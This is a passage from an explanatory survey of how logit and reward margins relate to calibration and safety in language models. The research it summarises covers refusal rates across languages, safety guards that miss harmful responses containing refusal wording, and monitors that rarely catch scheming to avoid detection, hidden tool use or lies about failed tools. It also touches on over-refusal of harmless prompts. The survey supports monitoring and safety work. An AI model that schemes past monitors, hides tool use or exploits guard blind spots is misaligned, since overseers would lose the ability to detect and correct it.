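BASC can also adjust token probabilities directly. This lowered their ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 but left the AUROC about the same (0.647). In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain why such a correction has limits. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, 80% of the answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated and lowers the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The mistakes are still easy to predict from the questions, but no function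 of the confidence can separate them from the right answers, because every answer has the same confidence.

Token gaps work best where each answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice tests, because the wording problem doesn't arise. On such tests, Dutta and colleagues found clearly larger gaps for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Treating hallucinations as unfamiliar inputs

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two scores that two of them had designed to recognise images of unknown classes. The first score uses the distance to the decision boundary in feature space. This distance is the logit gap between the chosen token and an alternative, divided by the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors.

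The method averages this distance over the k most likely alternatives, divides the result by the features' distance from a central point, and averages over all tokens in the response.

The central point should be the average of the features in the training data, but outsiders usually can't compute that average for a language model. Liu and colleagues instead used the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. For a last layer without offsets, this point is zero.

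The second score measures how closely the feature vector aligns in direction with the chosen token's weight vector. When the central point is zero, this score equals the top logit divided by the length of the feature vector.

The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

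| Score | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 |
| Closeness to the chosen token's weights | 0.661 |
| Distance to the boundary, 1 alternative | 0.686 |
| Distance to the boundary, 1,000 alternatives | 0.692 |
| Distance to the boundary, all alternatives | 0.682 |

The distance score beat perplexity by about 0.06, and using just one alternative token gave nearly all of that improvement. A suitably scaled margin can therefore outperform the average token probability, even though it ignores almost all of the vocabulary. The researchers report that their scores also beat various other detectors across several kinds of reasoning task and several model types and sizes.

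The analogy with unknown classes is loose because an image classifier has no correct option for an image of an unknown class, while a language model's vocabulary nearly always contains the tokens of the right answer. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so their results show that the scores can detect errors but don't show that the errors come from unfamiliar questions.

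### Calibration when the language, subject or task changes

Zollo and colleagues also calibrated BASC on one kind of question and tested it on another. For the language shift, they grouped mathematics problems in eight languages by language, such as Romance and non-Romance, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. The other shifts were between two mathematics data sets and among three sets of factual or scientific questions. The table gives the average ECE.

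| Score | New language | New mathematics data | New question-answering data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities adjusted by BASC | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Score learned by BASC | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score did best among the methods that need only one response, though its advantage over raw token probabilities on new mathematics data was small. Adjusting the token probabilities made them worse on that data, probably because the same token probability corresponded to a different rate of agreement in each data set. BASC's formal guarantee also does not apply when the questions come from a different source.

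*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence as a number instead of using token probabilities. The model gives one estimate before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewards the first estimate for matching the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second for matching whether this answer is right. For a target t and stated confidence p, the reward is 1 − (p − t)². The model also gets a reward for answering correctly, since it could otherwise score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

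They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters only on mathematics problems, then tested the second estimate on difficult science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The third to fifth columns show the ECE of the stated confidence.

| Test | Model | Trained only to answer correctly | Best other calibration method | CALIBER | AUROC of CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
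| Mathematics | 7B | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

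CALIBER's improvements carried over well to GPQA and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where both models were right only about 5% of the time, they remained badly overconfident. On GPQA, the smaller model's average confidence was reasonable, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.585).

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CALM, a method that changes the token probabilities themselves by adjusting a model at two linked levels. The lower level trains the model to give the right answers in its training data, using a separate temperature and offset for each token. The upper level chooses those temperatures and offsets to spread the model's predictions on other questions as widely as possible, while the lower level keeps the predictions from becoming uniform.

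The four models tested had been trained on human preferences, which often makes models overconfident. The test was a mixture of multiple-choice questions, many on science and medicine. For the results in the table, CALM was trained on general instructions, and the temperature for temperature scaling also came from a different domain than the test.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, CALM |
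|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

A temperature fitted on the wrong domain increased the calibration error for two of the four models. CALM reduced it for all four, but Mistral lost about eight points of accuracy. When the researchers fitted the temperature on questions like those in the test, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.022 to 0.059, lower than CALM's on every model. Temperature scaling is therefore the better first choice for an engineer who has labelled examples of the new task. CALM also relies on the models being overconfident, because it spreads out their predictions, which would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

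For questions with free-form answers, Jin and colleagues grouped sampled responses by meaning and used each group's share of the responses as the confidence in that answer. When CALM was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, it lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. The calibration errors of the three methods cannot be compared directly, because each study used different models, questions and definitions of confidence.

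### When the logits are not available

Someone who uses a model through a company's servers may not see its logits. Dey and colleagues note that such services may provide token log-probabilities but not the model's internal states. The logit margin can be computed from the top two log-probabilities alone, while distances in feature space also require the model's weights. Entropy depends on how many tokens the service reports. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reducing the list from 50 tokens to 10 lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.626.

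If a service provides only text, an engineer can still ask for a stated confidence or compare several responses. BASC works here too. Zollo and colleagues used a small separate model to convert each question and response into features, and the results (ECE 0.083 and AUROC 0.705) were almost the same as with the original model's internal states.

No model in these experiments had more than 72 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the strongest current systems. Yeom and colleagues expect to find the same rise in confident wrong tokens in other openly available models, but they can't check closed ones without access to the first token's probabilities.

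## Can margins warn of unsafe behaviour in language models?

Margins give some warning of unsafe behaviour, but they do so inconsistently when the type of failure or the language is new. A reward model is right more often when it scores one response far above another. Safety classifiers catch some kinds of failure absent from their training data but miss others almost completely, and a threshold chosen for one set of languages may fail in another. Logits are more dependable for the narrower task of estimating how often a model fails on prompts that engineers already have.

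### Reward margins

Engineers often train language models with the help of a reward model, which scores responses to a prompt. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that response y is better than response y′ to

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where r is the score. The difference r(y) − r(y′) is the reward margin, and the formula is the same one that turns a two-class logit margin into confidence at a temperature of 1.

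Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models without such pairs. They took about 186,000 responses from real conversations and had a language model judge how satisfied the users were from their later messages. They tested two versions on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the model must pick the better of two responses. At the middle level of difficulty, the versions were right on 77% and 78% of pairs. On pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy was 87%, which implies roughly 70% on the rest.

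The reward models were not trained on this benchmark, so the margin's ability to rank errors carried over to new data. The expected calibration error was only 2.8%, but this is weaker evidence of calibration on new data because the researchers fitted the conversion from margins to probabilities on half of the same benchmark.

Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on these complaints can learn to penalise refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained the smaller version without this correction, its accuracy on pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, so the reward margin favoured the harmful response in more than 70% of those pairs. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on chat, mathematics and programming changed by at most one percentage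 point.

### Margins and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a bound on how often a reward model ranks new pairs correctly. Let Δ* be the true margin between two responses and Δ the margin that the reward model gives them. If the error |Δ − Δ*| is smaller than |Δ*|, then Δ has the same sign as Δ*. The model can therefore make larger errors on pairs with larger true margins and still rank them correctly.

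The size of the errors depends on what the researchers call connectivity. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the reward model could learn. Connectivity, λ, is the smallest possible value of

(average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² over the training comparisons) / (average variance of f − g among responses to the same test prompt).

If λ is small, two functions can nearly agree on every training comparison and still disagree widely on the test responses, so the training data can't show which is right. Suppose the training data compares long responses only with long ones and short responses only with short ones. Adding 5 to the score of every long response then changes no training margin but changes every comparison between a long and a short response, so λ is zero.

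With high probability, for every k above 0,

accuracy ≥ P(|Δ*| ≥ k) − C / (k²λ),

where C is larger for more flexible reward models and smaller for larger training sets. The reason is that C/λ limits the average squared error of the margins. By Markov's inequality, at most a share C/(k²λ) of test pairs can then have an error of k or more.

Suppose C/λ is 0.1 and 90% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 1. With k = 1, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 80%. Halving the connectivity lowers the guarantee to 70%. If the true margins were twice as large and C/λ stayed at 0.1, k = 2 would guarantee 87.5%. The theorem assumes that the training comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true scores.

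Experiments on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true scores, mostly agreed with the theory. Spreading the true scores further apart without changing their order made them easier to learn, especially from few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the true margins were already large.

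Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real data sets, using the same fixed features from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, which covers general requests.

| Training data | Average reward margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
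| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The model trained on SHP had the smallest average margin but was more accurate than two models with margins above 10. Those two were trained on safety-focused data, which has low connectivity to general requests. Across the four models, the Kendall correlation with accuracy is 0 for the average margin and 0.33 for connectivity. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a larger average margin need not mean better performance on new data.

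These margins come from the trained reward models, while the bound concerns the true margins, which nobody can observe for real preferences. The "correct" answers also came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. The test measured transfer from safety data to general requests, but an engineer worried about safety would want to know about transfer in the opposite direction.

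### What a preference for refusing measures

Models trained for safety should refuse harmful requests, so one might look for a margin between refusing and complying. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, define one as

ln Σ exp(z_r) − ln Σ exp(z_c),

where the first sum runs over tokens associated with refusing and the second over tokens associated with complying. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities. If words like "Sorry" have a total probability of 0.6 and words like "Sure" have 0.2, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding up several tokens reduces the problem of alternative wordings, but the score still describes only the next token.

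A refusal can begin in many ways, so the probability of one phrase can be a poor measure of it. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of the words "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. This log-probability was very low even for prompts the model refused. They also fitted a linear model to estimate it from the network's internal features. The threshold on this estimate that best separated refused from answered harmful prompts was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. This threshold classified 67.3% of held-out prompts correctly, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Some of the errors come from the linear model rather than the choice of words.

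The position of the token matters too, particularly in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In six such Qwen models, Weng and colleagues measured how much more the feed-forward parts of the network raised the refusal score for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. This difference stayed small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. Yet at every position they sampled, a simple classifier could use the network's internal signals to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A low refusal score in the middle of the reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the model has failed to detect the harm or that it will comply.

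The opening of a response does not determine the rest, because a model can refuse at first and then provide harmful content, or begin agreeably and end in a refusal.

A margin over whole responses avoids some of these problems. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a written refusal with a helpful answer to the same prompt and defines the refusal preference margin as

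ln p(refusal | prompt) − ln p(helpful answer | prompt).

That study uses harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so a smaller margin is better. The margin depends heavily on length. If a refusal has 15 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and an answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the margin is −10.4 + 21.1 = 10.7 in favour of refusing, although each token of the answer is more probable. The margin also covers only one refusal and one answer out of a huge number of possible ones. It works better for comparing two versions of a model on the same pairs, as the paper does, because the lengths are the same for both.

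### Refusals after a change of training or language

Training a model to reason can change how it handles harmful requests. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They measured a refusal signal in the hidden states rather than the logits. The signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the others.

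Most of the sampled responses from two of the reasoning models began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including responses in which the model eventually refused. The most probable first token is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. However, when the researchers made responses begin with a safety-related word such as "Safety", the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe responses fell from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

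The 8-billion-parameter model had by far the larger drop relative to its instruction-tuned counterpart, but it gave fewer unsafe responses than the other model. The size of the drop was therefore not a good guide to which of these two models was less safe.

The same model can refuse harmful requests less often in one language than in another. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. These figures are rough. Each language had only 14 requests, and the English versions were more direct than the others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of wording. The program that counted refusals also looked for English phrases, so it could have missed refusals in other languages.

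*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tests Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same prompts translated into 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages common on the web, 78.9% in less common ones and 43.9% in the rarest, such as Khmer and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the rarest languages, so they were not refusing at random.

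The researchers also computed a harmfulness score from each model's hidden states. The score is how far a new prompt lies along the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one in the common languages. Its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was above 0.85 in most languages, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in the rarest languages than in the common ones.

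A score can therefore rank prompts well even when its threshold fails. Suppose scores in English are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 5 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. A threshold of 3 catches 98% of the harmful prompts. If every score is 2 points lower in another language, the AUROC doesn't change, but the same threshold catches only half of the harmful prompts.

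### Safety classifiers that trust refusals

Many companies add a separate safety classifier, called a guard, that flags harmful conversations. Like any classifier, a guard can learn shortcuts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two widely used training sets for guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In the other set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". Training on such data gives a guard little evidence that a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

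The researchers tested nine guards on harmful responses that contained refusal wording. In one test, this wording led the guard trained on WildGuardMix to miss 38% of all the harmful responses, compared with 0.7% when the responses contained neutral sentences instead. Two guards trained on the second data set missed 16% and 22%. Two others, whose training data included more varied safe responses, missed about 5%, nearly the same as with neutral sentences. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

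Suppressing a small number of internal components reduced the average miss rate from 16.4% to 3.4% across seven guards and largely preserved their ordinary accuracy. The study reports the guards' verdicts but not their margins, so it doesn't show whether low margins would have flagged the misses.

### Estimating how often rare failures occur

A failure that happens once in a million responses is unlikely to appear in testing but almost certain to appear in wide use. Logits can help to estimate how often it will happen. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a second version of the model that has been altered to refuse much less often. They blend the two versions' logits at every token:

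α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (altered logits).

The blended model is the original model at α = 1 and the altered one at α = 0. The researchers measure how often it complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extend it to α = 1.

A case with only two tokens, one for refusing and one for complying, shows why this might work. Suppose refusing leads by 8 in the original model and complying leads by 3 in the altered one. The refusal margin in the blend is then 11α − 3, and the probability of complying is 1 / (1 + exp(11α − 3)). When this probability is small, its logarithm is close to 3 − 11α, which is linear in α. The probabilities at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are 7.6%, 2.7% and 0.9%. Extending a line through their logarithms to α = 1 gives 0.037%, and the true value is 0.034%. Real responses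 involve many tokens, so for them the straight line is an observed pattern, not a mathematical result.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would produce at least one harmful response in 100,000. The method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. This shows that it ranks prompts by risk efficiently, but not that it accurately estimates each prompt's rate of harmful responses.

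Another approach, importance sampling, draws responses from a version of the model that fails more often and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under that version. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 weighted responses per prompt usually gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. In Pernice and Aranguri's test, extending the line worked better than importance sampling.

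Both methods need another version of the model in which the failure is common, and a reliable way to recognise the failure. Extending the line also assumes that the trend stays straight beyond the measured points. Importance sampling works poorly if the two versions differ too much, because a few responses with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Both methods estimate risk only for the prompts that engineers give them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest probabilities of a bad response in a small sample of queries to forecast risk over a larger number. This forecast can still fail if the later queries come from a different source than the sample.

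### Thresholds on shifts that nobody tuned for

The hardest test for a safety margin is to fix its threshold on familiar data and then apply it to something new. Two of these studies did this, with mixed results.

Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on prompts in the common languages, using ten directions in the hidden states, and set its threshold using those languages too. They then used it to steer the models in the six rarest languages. When a prompt scored above the threshold, they strengthened the model's internal harmfulness signal, which makes refusal more likely. Otherwise they removed the signal. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points.

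| Model | Unmodified | Threshold from common languages | With 64 examples from the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The old threshold worked for Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse than it was with no intervention. An engineer with data from only the common languages would have had no obvious way to predict which result to expect. The test was also not completely free of tuning, because ten directions was the number that did best in a comparison on the rarest languages, although other numbers did nearly as well.

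After the adjustment with 64 examples, harmful prompts that the models still answered were on average closer to the threshold than those they newly refused, so a small margin was a useful warning. But in 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier correctly labelled the prompt harmful and the model answered anyway. The margin showed whether the classifier detected the harm, which only partly determines the model's behaviour.

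*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests guards on failures absent from their safety training. Commercial guards' training already covers most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guards on a restricted set of conversations. They set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With only two classes, this threshold is equivalent to one on the margin.

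They also combined the guard with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words a low probability. The other was the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's features and those of familiar safe conversations. They gave each detector as much weight as possible without reducing the share of familiar failures caught, and used no examples of the new failures. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

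| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Prompts designed to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
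| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Over the seven new kinds of failure, the guard alone caught 31% on average and the full combination caught 39%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar failures.) The guard's margin therefore predicted some failures that nobody had used to tune it. But on insecure code and lies about tools, the guard did worse than random flagging, which would catch 1% at this threshold, because it scored those conversations as safer than many that were safe.

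Perplexity missed the dishonest uses of tools because only a few words in each conversation were unusual, and averaging over all the words hid them. Distance helped most when a conversation's features were far from those of familiar conversations. Taking the highest score from five guards didn't help, because the guards tended to make the same mistakes. Larger guards did better, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the best combination of detectors did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Training on six of the seven kinds of failure clearly improved detection of the seventh for some kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

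Detectors of unfamiliar text also flag text that is unfamiliar but harmless. The guard with distance flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's familiar data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average share of failures caught. The guard alone flagged none of the safe Swahili conversations, but the benchmark has no unsafe ones to test whether it would catch them. A guard whose scores fall in rarer languages, as Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness scores did, would also leave unsafe conversations unflagged.
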